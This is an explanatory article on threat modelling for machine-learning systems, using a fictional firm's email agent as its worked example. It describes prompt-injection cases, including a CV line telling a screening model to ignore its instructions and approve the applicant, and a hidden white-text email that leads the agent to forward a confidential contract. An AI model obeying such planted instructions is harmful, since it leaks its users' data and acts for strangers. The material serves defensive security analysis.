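# Threat modelling for deployed machine-learning systems: why basic failures dominate and when the design must change

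## What is a threat model for a deployed machine-learning system?

A threat model is a statement of what a system has to protect, who or what could harm it and how, and what its writers have assumed. Software engineers use threat models to find weaknesses while changes are still easy to make. The practice predates the current wave of machine learning (Microsoft employees did important work on it from about 1999), but it now has to cover systems that contain machine learning, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Such systems filter spam, flag phishing pages, screen job applicants and read email.

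Machine learning also has its own security field, adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of trained programs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the field produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Many practitioners have paid this research little attention. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, attribute this to actual attackers' use of simple tactics, which leads companies to spend their effort elsewhere. Anyone deciding what to defend first needs to know whether attackers would use simple tactics against their own system too, and they can work that out by building a threat model.

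### Four questions

A common way to organise the work comes from Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives the questions as follows:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

He refined the wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to paraphrase it. Asking "What are we building?", for instance, would lead a team to re-examine everything that already exists, when it can more easily change what is still under construction. This advice has to be applied somewhat more broadly to machine learning in use, because the data that reach a trained program shift over time and its performance tends to decay, so the system changes even when nobody is working on it.

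Shostack made the question "What can go wrong?" deliberately broader than "What's a threat?" so that more people would offer more answers and teams would avoid arguing about terminology.

Answers to "What are we going to do about it?" include reducing a risk, eliminating it, accepting it, or transferring it to someone else. A point fix blocks one known weakness without changing the system's structure. A design change prevents or limits a whole class of failures by altering what the system can do, which data it may combine or who must approve an action. Shostack's white paper gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which nobody uses again. Its operators could apply a point fix by patching a hole in the server that stores the pictures, or change the design by no longer collecting them, which would leave no pictures to steal.

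To compare such options a team needs some measure of what each failure costs. Expected loss is the usual one:

expected loss = occasions per year × chance of harm on each occasion × cost of the harm

An occasion can be an attempted attack or a situation in which the system could err. Suppose a clerical error could occur on 100,000 occasions a year, occurs on 1% of them and costs £20 each time. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. If someone tries an ingenious attack once a decade, with a 50% chance of success and a cost of £100,000, the expected loss is £5,000 a year. In practice, the frequencies, probabilities and costs are usually guesses.

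"Did we do a good job?" covers both effectiveness and efficiency. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of 15 practitioners that includes Shostack, uses "a good enough job" instead. Shostack accepts that this wording suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run. In security, the question is harder than it looks because adaptive attackers know of a defence and change their attacks to suit it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, point out that attackers who knew how defences worked have repeatedly beaten ones with high benchmark scores. Passing a test against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore little evidence that a defence will work.

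### The model and the system around it

Asked what they are working on, people in machine learning tend to answer "a model". The model is only the trained component. The system is everything deployed around it as well, including data, code, permissions and people. In its simplest form it is a pipeline:

input → preprocessing → model → later processing → action

A recruiter might use a tool to screen job applicants. The input is a CV that an applicant uploads. Preprocessing code extracts the text from the file. The model, here a language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues), scores the CV against the job's requirements. Later processing compares the score with a threshold, and the action is an email that invites or rejects the applicant. If the extraction code drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, the applicant can get the wrong email even if the model correctly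 scores the text it receives.

Real pipelines often contain several models, and some inputs never reach any of them. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of network intrusion detectors, which divert traffic that matches a known signature. Pipelines also contain trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees. The upload form is one, because a stranger's file enters the employer's software there.

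An attacker can succeed even when the model answers correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and others that exploited the preprocessing step of an image-recognition system. That step changed what the picture showed, and the model correctly labelled the altered picture, so a better classifier would not have helped. In another case, Nassi and others made real cars stop by showing them "phantom" human figures with no depth. The attack worked because the cars' developers had set them to give priority to human silhouettes, so the whole system responded as intended.

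Evtimov and colleagues found similar problems in deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They often traced vulnerabilities to the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these faults. When one model let an invalid input through, the models after it had to process data outside the range for which they were valid.

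### Describing an attacker

Security researchers describe attackers of machine learning by their goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. In most papers, all four concern only the model. Apruzzese and colleagues extend each to the whole system, because real attackers deal with systems and rarely interact with a model directly.

| Element | For the model alone | For the whole system |
|---|---|---|
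| Goal | Make the model misclassify, stop it working, copy it, or extract private training data | Also fool the classifier and a human at once, or damage every customer who shares the service |
| Knowledge | Training data, input features, algorithm | Also the preprocessing and every other component |
| Capability | Alter training data; choose inputs and observe outputs | Only the inputs that can really reach the model, the exact form of output that comes back, and the route by which training data arrive |
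| Strategy | Compute a misleading input; plant training examples | Also tamper with source code or hardware and ignore the model |

The extension can make an attacker weaker or stronger. An attacker who knows a model perfectly but knows nothing about its preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system, and may fail for that reason. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who manipulates the source code can corrupt a model without changing any of its training data.

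Papers often call an attacker who knows everything "white-box", one who knows nothing "black-box", and one in between "grey-box". Vassilev and colleagues keep these terms. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to drop them, and their evidence is good. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, one uses "white-box" for an attacker who cannot see the training data, while another calls much the same attacker "grey-box". It is also often unclear whether the box is the model or the system. They propose that researchers instead name each component, say whether the attacker's knowledge of it is perfect, limited or zero, and specify whether "access" means reading or writing. In those terms, the typical applicant to the recruiter's tool has zero knowledge of the model, can write one input, and cannot read the score.

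How much an attacker can learn by trial and error depends on how much of the system outsiders can see. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the self-driving software OpenPilot. A closed system, such as Google Translate, is proprietary. Users can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the code or components, and some providers charge a fee or limit the number of queries. An invisible system is one that ordinary users cannot readily observe in operation. For example, an employee on a monitored network may not know whether, when or why the system reacted, and any feedback may arrive late or through another system. These labels depend on the observer, since every system is open to its own developers.

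Hiding a model's output from attackers rules out many attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial phishing detector whose verdict a phisher could learn only by subscribing to the product, fetching the phishing page and waiting for it to appear on a blocklist. That rules out attacks that need thousands of quick answers from the detector, but it doesn't affect attacks that need none.

### Names for the attacks

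An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the research concerns small-perturbation attacks, which change a correctly handled input within a fixed mathematical limit. Critics doubt that real attackers observe any such limit. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and so influences what the model learns. Model theft means obtaining a copy of a model or the details of its internals. Attackers can take the files or use what researchers call model extraction, which means sending queries and working backwards from the answers.

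In prompt injection, a language model reads material and follows text in it as if that text were an instruction from its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" when the user carries out the attack through the prompt. An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, a browser or a code interpreter. Prompt injection can make an agent send a message or delete a file, whereas the same attack on a chatbot would produce only a bad answer.

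### Basic failures

A basic failure is one that needs no specialised machine-learning technique to cause. It can result from an ordinary error, a leaked password or a crude trick. A failure can be basic regardless of how much damage it does or how hard it is to prevent.

A basic failure can also fall under one of the names above. A phisher who blurs a company's logo so that a detector cannot read it has designed an input to make a model err, so the page is an adversarial example in the broad sense used here. It is also a basic failure, because anyone with an image editor can blur a logo. Prompt injections can likewise be as basic as a sentence in plain English, though some researchers generate the injected text with an optimisation algorithm.

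Attacks written in plain English show why a threat model needs separate columns for "easy to cause" and "easy to prevent". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This takes no skill, and the candidate does not need to see the score, so hiding the recruiter's tool from candidates would not help.

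He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. This attack is nearly 30 years old and can also be simple, but parameterised queries prevent it by keeping commands and data apart, so the database can never treat the visitor's text as a command. After a decade of breaches, SQL injection is now rare on websites. Language models have no equivalent separation, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. Filtering for known phrases does not solve the problem, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

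David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that developers should try to reduce its likelihood and impact. This is an expert's judgement about current language models, and he doesn't prove that prevention is impossible. It agrees with what Evtimov and colleagues found in 2020 in quite different systems, where unsophisticated attacks were "more probable and just as hard to defend against". A manager therefore can't assume that the budget for a quick repair will be enough to fix a "basic" failure.

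### Harms that need no attacker

Threat modelling usually focuses on adversaries. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* explains "what can go wrong" as the impact of malicious actors who attack successfully. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is narrower. It excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary, and it leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. This scope is sensible for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but a team that used the catalogue as its whole threat model would omit both a model that is wrong without being attacked and the theft of an administrator's password.

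The list should be longer for a deployed system, because expected loss does not depend on malice. The recruiter loses the same good candidate whether a rival cheated or the extraction code dropped a column. Malicious and accidental harms also share causes. Evtimov and colleagues observed that unusual inputs, even when no attacker had sent them, pushed models and the code behind them into undefined behaviour, and that this behaviour revealed information useful to an attacker. Gary McGraw, presenting a catalogue of 78 machine-learning risks from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, also notes that some security risks can arise without an attacker.

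Including so many kinds of problem has drawbacks. *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reviewed that catalogue and complained that its entries were hard to compare, because some were things an attacker could do, some were things that could go wrong without an attacker, and some, such as legal trouble, were consequences. Shostack also warns that as analysts look at larger parts of a system, a smaller share of their findings is useful to the people building it. Both complaints are good reasons to record causes separately from consequences and to state whose view the analysis takes, but an analysis that does this can still list accidents.

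The choice of view matters most when the system itself does the harm. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* separates threats to a system, such as prompt injection and model theft, from threats that come from it, such as a phishing email someone used it to write. If the recruiter's tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, that harm comes from the system and belongs in its threat model, even though nobody attacked anything.

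## How do you build a threat model for a real system?

Shostack's four questions let a team choose what to write down and in what order. One order that works is to define the system's boundaries, list the harms its owner could not accept, and then look for ways those harms could happen.

A fictional firm of 500 people gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant is an agent that reads their mail, searches the web and sends messages on request, and nobody has to approve the messages first. The firm rents the language model from a supplier and wrote the surrounding code itself. That code fetches mail with a service credential, a key that identifies a program instead of a person. The administrator who set up the credential gave it access to every mailbox because that was quicker than arranging 500 separate permissions.

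### Scope, assets and unacceptable outcomes

The team first decides what the analysis will cover. Here it covers the mail server, the firm's own code, the model, the web search, the tool that sends messages, the logs, the service credential, and the people who use and administer the system. The team leaves out the supplier's data centre and model training because it cannot inspect either, and it records its assumptions about both.

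It is easy to draw the scope of a threat model too wide, or to limit it to the parts that use AI. The Dutch NCSC (2025) reports that organisations still struggle to keep the scope manageable, to get documentation of their own software and to follow up on the results. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a real system much like the invented firm's, which processes customers' emails and writes market reports for them. They analysed only the processes that used a language model and the data going in and out. That suited their research question, but at the invented firm the same scope could leave out the place where the service credential is kept.

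Next the team lists the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, and says for each one what would be unacceptable:

- Confidential mail and attachments: someone outside the firm obtains them.
- The firm's word: a client acts on a false message that the assistant sent.
- The mail archive: someone deletes or alters messages and the firm cannot restore them.
- Working time: staff lose email for more than a day.

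A clumsy summary or a slow reply is a nuisance, so neither goes on the list.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends this starting point. It describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The team begins with possible impacts and works backwards to the paths an adversary could take. It judges impact by what the system can do and where people use it. The same language model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story. By that test, the firm should worry most about the assistant's ability to send messages. If the assistant could only show text to the employee who asked, that employee could catch a bad answer before it reached anyone else.

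### Data flows and trust boundaries

The team then draws a data-flow diagram. The usual notation has four kinds of element: external entities (people and outside services), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The main path through the assistant looks like this:

outside sender → mail server → firm's code → model → sending tool → recipient

The employee's request and web search results also reach the model. The service credential is in a data store that the firm's code reads.

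The choice of symbol affects which threats the team considers. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, found that earlier analysts had drawn a machine-learning model as an external entity. The standard checklist has only two questions about external entities, and neither would prompt those analysts to consider whether someone could tamper with the model or steal it. In their diagram of a healthcare system, Jaal and Bahsi drew the place that holds the trained models as a data store, which brings up both tampering and theft. The firm's supplier really is an outside party, but the assistant's standing instructions, which tell the model how to behave, belong to the firm and need a separate symbol.

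The next step is to draw trust boundaries, which Jaal and Bahsi place according to what a malicious actor could reach. They examine each flow that crosses a boundary and both of its ends, and skip any element that interacts only with others inside the same boundary. This saves work, but it leaves anything wrongly placed on the safe side unexamined. They found 18 threats, 10 conventional and 8 specific to machine learning. Four experts reviewed the results and agreed that the threats were relevant, but one said the list lacked human error and rogue employees, and another said it lacked insiders.

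Beginners tend to skimp on this step. In the university course described in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024), many of the teams that lost marks had drawn only an overview that didn't show all the components and trust boundaries.

Strangers' text enters the assistant through the mail server and the web search, and the firm's data go to the supplier with each request. Those trust boundaries are easy to see on the diagram. Another is harder to see because it lies inside the text that the firm's code assembles for the model, where the model cannot reliably tell the employee's request from instructions in a stranger's email or a web page. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. Under that assumption, the arrow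 from the model to the sending tool also crosses a trust boundary.

Microsoft's earlier guidance drew the boundaries differently. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told reviewers to assume that an attacker had compromised both the training data and its provider. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. The guidance is useful mainly for its long list of review questions, such as how a team would notice outputs that were wrong but triggered no error. It also says that ordinary security must come first, because failures there make attacks on machine learning easier. But it predates companies connecting language models to mailboxes, and many of its questions concern training data. The firm trains no models, so it can only put those questions to its supplier.

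### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from six categories of threat. Applied to the assistant, it gives entries like these:

| Category | Meaning | Example in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another person or program | An outsider logs in with the service credential |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | A former contractor edits the assistant's standing instructions |
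| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | The logs cannot show whether an employee or the assistant sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains information they should not have | The assistant copies a contract into a reply to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | A flood of very long emails uses up the firm's quota with the supplier |
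| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A stranger's email makes the assistant use an employee's right to send mail |

Analysts choose which of the six STRIDE categories to apply according to the type of element. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen set out the standard mapping in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. A process is open to all six, an external entity only to spoofing and repudiation, and a data flow or data store to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. (Some versions add repudiation for data stores.) For each pairing, STRIDE supplies a tree of typical threats, and the analysts discard those that their stated assumptions rule out. Working through every pairing is tedious, but it makes analysts consider components such as the credential store even when their attention is on the model.

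Analysing one element at a time can miss threats that arise only from the interaction between components. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes this limitation in an application of STRIDE to an electricity-grid testbed, although the method worked well for single components. A hostile email to the assistant is one such threat. The mail server delivers a message, the firm's code fetches it, the model follows an instruction and the sending tool sends what it receives. Each component works as intended, so an analyst who checks them separately may find nothing wrong.

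Analysts using STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE for machine learning, begin with the assets and work out how each could fail. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, take this step from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers in aerospace and other industries use to find weaknesses in a design. The analysts write down what each asset is for, what it must not do and how it could fall short. They decide which of six security properties a failure would violate: authenticity, integrity, non-repudiability, confidentiality, availability or authorisation. Each property corresponds to one STRIDE category.

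Mauri and Damiani tried this on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Its training data need authenticity and integrity, so the relevant threats are spoofing and tampering. The devices at the plants sign their readings, so an attacker could not easily add fake ones. But the company adds the labels (the correct answers the model learns from) afterwards, so an attacker on the company's platform could still flip the labels on genuine readings.

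For the email assistant, the most useful part of STRIDE-AI is asking what an asset must not do, which applies to accidents as well as attacks. Its worked tables mostly cover the data and models that a company produces during training, and the firm has few of those. Jaal and Bahsi also complain that the method is complex for security staff who do not know safety engineering, and that its link to the data-flow diagram is unclear. Mauri and Damiani demonstrated the method on one case and did not test it with other users.

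### Actors, access and motives

A list of threats is little help in judging likelihood until the team knows who could carry them out. For each actor, the team notes what that person can read or write, as Apruzzese and colleagues advise, and why they might attack.

| Actor | Access | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger with an employee's address | Writes text that the assistant will read; sees output only if it replies | Theft of client data, payment fraud |
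| Owner of a web page | Writes text that a search may return | Fraud, or promoting a product |
| Employee | Writes requests; reads answers from their own mailbox | Convenience, curiosity, a grudge |
| Administrator | Reads the credential and logs; writes the standing instructions | A grudge; also a target for other people's phishing |
| Someone inside the supplier | May read what the firm sends; may change the model | Espionage, or theft to order |

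A stranger can be on this list without an account, knowledge of the model or access to the building, and the firm cannot remove strangers from it without giving up email.

Microsoft's red team links actors to the rest of the analysis with a record format it calls an ontology. Each record names the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques used, the weakness that made them work, and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that summarises email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with a hidden instruction (the technique). The model has difficulty distinguishing instructions from data (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link, which could lead to stolen data or malware (the impact). The actor can also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the same list can include accidents and attacks. The format doesn't help a team find the entries,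 so the team still needs a diagram or a list of harms to work out where to look.

Where possible, the red team refers to MITRE ATLAS for techniques. ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. The firm's team can look up prompt injection there and get ideas for its tests. According to Mauri and Damiani, ATLAS draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and academic research. An entry is therefore evidence that an attack is possible, but the team has to read the supporting case to learn whether any criminal has used it. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it does not cover accidents such as a misaddressed email.

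### Failures without an attacker

The team now goes through the same diagram assuming that everyone means well. Mauri and Damiani's failure-analysis questions work here with little change: how could this part fail to do its job, how could it do something nobody intended, and what has gone wrong with it before?

It is easy to think of ways the assistant could fail. It could pick the wrong one of two clients called Harris, or attach a draft containing the firm's internal pricing because the draft and the final version have almost the same name. It could also leave a deadline out of a summary, or send each message twice after a software update.

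Most of these failures produce no error message. The sending tool reports success, and the firm finds out when the wrong client calls. Every entry should therefore include the question Marshall and colleagues ask about silently wrong outputs, and the name of the person who would notice the failure.

### From each harm to its cheapest route

By now the team has a long list and needs to know how each unacceptable outcome would most easily come about. An attack tree helps with this. The harm goes at the top, with the ways of causing it as branches underneath, and each branch splits further into steps. If the attacker has a choice of branches, the cost of the harm is the cost of the cheapest one. If the attacker must complete several steps, their costs add up:

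cost of alternatives = lowest cost among them

cost of required steps = sum of their costs

Suppose the harm is that an outsider obtains a confidential contract. The figures are invented:

- Steal the service credential: phish an administrator (£300), then log in and search the mailboxes (£50). Total £350.
- Send a hostile email: write it and try a few versions (£40). The assistant reads it and sends the file at no further cost. Total £40.
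- Use an optimised attack: rent computing time (£1,000), pay a specialist (£4,000) and send the resulting text by email (£10). Total £5,010.
- Bribe an employee: £5,000.

The cheapest route costs £40. That would not change if the supplier made the model immune to optimised text, so the firm would be no safer from a thief who looks for the easiest way in. If the firm instead stopped the assistant from sending files to outsiders, the cheapest remaining route would cost £350 and go through the administrator.

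The ranking depends on guesses about how often each attack succeeds as well as what it costs. If only one hostile email in ten worked and each attempt cost £40, a thief would spend about £400 per contract on average, and phishing the administrator would be cheaper provided it worked most of the time. The team also records the reach of each route next to its cost, because the cheapest attack isn't necessarily the most damaging. The hostile email reaches only what one employee can read, while the administrator's credential opens 500 mailboxes.

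Mauri and Damiani's trees also mix ordinary and specialised routes. They considered how an attacker might impersonate the solar company's platform to feed false data to the model, and noted that cracking or phishing a password might be the easier way in if users logged in with only a username and password.

An attack tree contains only the branches that someone thought of. Jaal and Bahsi say that attack trees are powerful for showing how an attack would unfold but provide no way to model the system or search it systematically, which is why the diagram comes first. Accidents fit into a tree less neatly because no attacker spends resources to cause them. For accidents, the team can ask how many things have to go wrong together. In the case of the wrong attachment, only one thing does.

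### Assumptions, tests and revisions

Every step so far has relied on assumptions, and the team writes them down where others can challenge them. Scandariato and colleagues put this at the very start of STRIDE, since the assumptions decide which threats the analysts may drop. The firm's list might read:

1. Only the firm's own code can read the service credential.
2. That code limits each request to the mailbox of the employee who made it.
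3. The supplier does not keep the text it receives or show it to anyone.
4. Employees will notice an odd message in their "Sent" folder.

The fourth assumption is doubtful even without a test, because few people check that folder. The team should test the first two on the running system, because a diagram records what its authors believe about the system, which may be out of date. The team can search the firm's code repositories and logs for the credential, and try to log in with it from a computer outside the office. It can also ask the assistant for a colleague's mail, and revoke the credential and time how long the assistant keeps working. The third assumption needs a contract and some evidence from the supplier.

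To test the hostile email, the team plants a dummy contract in a test mailbox, emails instructions to that mailbox from an outside address and checks whether the system leaks the contract. One attempt is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. In one test of an image generator, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times. Even 50 failures in a row would not rule out the attack, because one that succeeds 6% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts in about one test in 20 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also assumes that the attacker never changes the wording.

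The team can skip tests for attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so hiding instructions in it would achieve nothing. A larger model may understand it. If the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one, a threat that the team had rightly ruled out can return without any change to the firm's own code.

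For this reason the threat model should name the events that reopen it. At the firm these would be:

- a new version of the model, or a new supplier;
- a new tool, permission or source of data for the assistant;
- the departure of anyone who knew the credential;
- a failed assumption;
- an incident or near miss, at the firm or at a company with a similar assistant.

Between these events, someone has to be responsible for each threat. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends recording the remaining risk of every threat that an organisation accepts, and warns that nobody can act on a list of threats that has no analysis of countermeasures. The developers whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed had similar, practical requests: templates, a short training session and a connection to the ticketing system where they already tracked their work.

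In most cases, the law requires less than this procedure. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but ordinarily not an office email assistant. NIST's guidance on AI risk is voluntary, and so is the AI security baseline from the European standards body ETSI, unless a law or contract makes it binding. Under the ETSI baseline, developers and operators are expected to model threats and review the results regularly.

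### Do the methods find more threats?

There is little evidence on whether one of these methods works better than another, and most of it comes from small studies of conventional software. Scandariato and colleagues watched 57 master's students apply STRIDE to an online publishing system. They concluded that STRIDE was not hard to learn but took a relatively long time and left many threats undiscovered. Their study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether another method would have missed fewer. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which people who used attack trees found more threats than those who wrote misuse cases (structured accounts of how someone might abuse a system), but the difference was not statistically significant.

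The most useful comparison for the procedure above comes from *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, in which Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues worked with 15 practitioners at two automotive companies. At each company, one team used ordinary STRIDE and the other used eSTRIDE, which first identifies the most important assets and then follows each from its source to its destination. For a truck's software update, for instance, only the software's integrity was a high priority, so the team could skip threats that would merely reveal or delay the update. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones.

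This supports listing the unacceptable outcomes before searching the diagram. The support is modest because only two teams used each method and neither case was about threats to machine learning. eSTRIDE also assumes that serious threats are found near important assets. Tuma and colleagues did not set out to test this assumption, but they saw nothing that contradicted it.

ThreatFinderAI is the best-documented attempt at a threat-modelling method for AI systems. It is asset-centred and has its own software. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into seven steps: set the objective, draw the architecture, identify the assets, find the threats, select those that apply, choose controls and estimate the remaining risk to the business. The user draws the system with symbols for components such as training data and prompts.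 The software then looks up matching threats in ATLAS and in catalogues from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

To test the software, four experts first analysed a healthcare platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without security expertise then analysed the same platform with the software. Four of them, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, identified all the relevant threats. However, the software's catalogue of 96 threats already included all 44 that the experts had found, so the participants had to recognise threats on a list, which is much easier than thinking of them. Nobody did the same task with a plain checklist, so the test can't show what the software added.

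A second trial shows how a narrow objective can leave a basic failure out of the analysis. A legal advisory company was considering a language model that would draft objection letters from its customer records. ThreatFinderAI suggested several threats to the confidentiality of those records, and the analysts narrowed them to three: leaks through the prompt, leaks through the output, and theft from the existing database. They then set the theft aside, because the company already knew about it and they wanted to study the risks of adopting the model. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a company that used the result as its whole threat model would miss what may well be the easiest way to steal the data.

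Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared ThreatFinderAI with two other AI-specific methods on the system that processes customers' emails. They checked all three against OWASP's top ten risks for applications built on language models. All three identified data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and exhaustion of computing resources. ThreatFinderAI and one other method also identified prompt injection, but the third, which builds on STRIDE, did not. None identified weaknesses in the software supply chain or "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than is safe.

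Seven developers of the system rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they had only read a report of the results and had not used the methods. The study covers one system, and matching threats to items on the OWASP list required judgement. Even so, the gap matters for the invented firm, whose assistant can read everything in an employee's mailbox and write to anyone in the world. A team that used only one of the three methods might never discuss whether the assistant should be able to do both.

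### Four threats to the assistant

The finished threat model would contain dozens of entries. These four differ in who causes them and how much skill they take:

| Threat | Who causes it | What makes it possible | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked service credential | An outsider who finds it in shared code or phishes an administrator | One key opens every mailbox and works from anywhere | All 500 people's mail is exposed |
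| Hostile email | A stranger who knows one employee's address | The assistant reads strangers' text, can see confidential mail and can send messages outside | Files in one employee's mailbox leave the firm |
| Wrong attachment | Nobody hostile; an employee in a hurry | Similar file names, and no check of the file against the recipient | One client reads another client's contract |
| Optimised attack on the model | A skilled attacker with computing time | Some inputs that look meaningless to people change what the model does | The same as for the hostile email |

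A thief with the leaked credential can bypass the model and read the mail directly, so the leak would be just as damaging if the model never made a mistake. An analyst using STRIDE will find this threat almost at once, under spoofing, if the credential store is on the diagram, but will miss it if the analysis covers only the model and its inputs.

The hostile email might look like an ordinary enquiry but include an instruction in white text at the bottom to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model reads the instruction, calls the sending tool and then writes a good summary. The attack depends on a combination of capabilities, so the record should list all of them, because removing any one would block this route.

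In the wrong-attachment case, the employee asks the assistant to send Harris the signed contract. There are two clients called Harris and two signed contracts, and the assistant chooses the more recent contract. The questions from failure analysis lead the team to this threat, and so does Microsoft's ontology if the team remembers to list a well-meaning actor. A catalogue of attacks would not.

In the optimised attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to obey a hidden instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that methods that use gradients (measurements of how small changes to the input would alter the output) take a lot of computation and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. The attacker would therefore have to compute the string on a similar model, hope that it also worked on the firm's, and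 still deliver it by email. The team keeps this threat on the list but ranks it last, with a note to review it if plain-English instructions stop working or if the firm moves to a model that anyone can download.

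## How do the attacks researchers study differ from the attacks systems face?

The optimised attack that the email firm ranked last resembles the small-perturbation attacks that researchers have studied most. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would need to keep their changes so small. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to set up the research problem they were criticising.

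### What an attacker is free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game and ask what its rules allow. They focus mainly on the attacker's action space, the range of inputs the attacker may submit. They distinguish five action spaces and look for a system that someone might plausibly attack in each way.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so little that nobody could tell it from the original | None found |
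| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks normal to a person | Someone banned from a building walks past its face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer writes an advert that a filter will let through |
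| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's viewers will put up with a cropped picture or footage of someone's television screen, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes, and real pirates do. The guards at the building don't know every banned person's face, so the disguise has to look like an ordinary face but not like the wearer's own. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. The thief is alone with the phone and can hold anything in front of it.

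Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. A less noticeable attack is often better, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input. Their search doesn't prove that no such case exists, and they call their scenarios sketches. They ask only that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons give at least one realistic example of where those rules apply.

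### The standard research game

Well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, although many never stated them. The attacker receives an input picked at random from the kind of data the model handles, adds a small change and wins if the model errs. The attacker looks for the most damaging change:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), among all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original input, such as a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. The attacker looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss the most. Researchers measure size in several ways, including the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, and the straight-line distance between the two pictures when each is treated as a list of numbers.

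The second formula gives the defence its score:

error under attack = the share of inputs for which f(x + δ*) ≠ y

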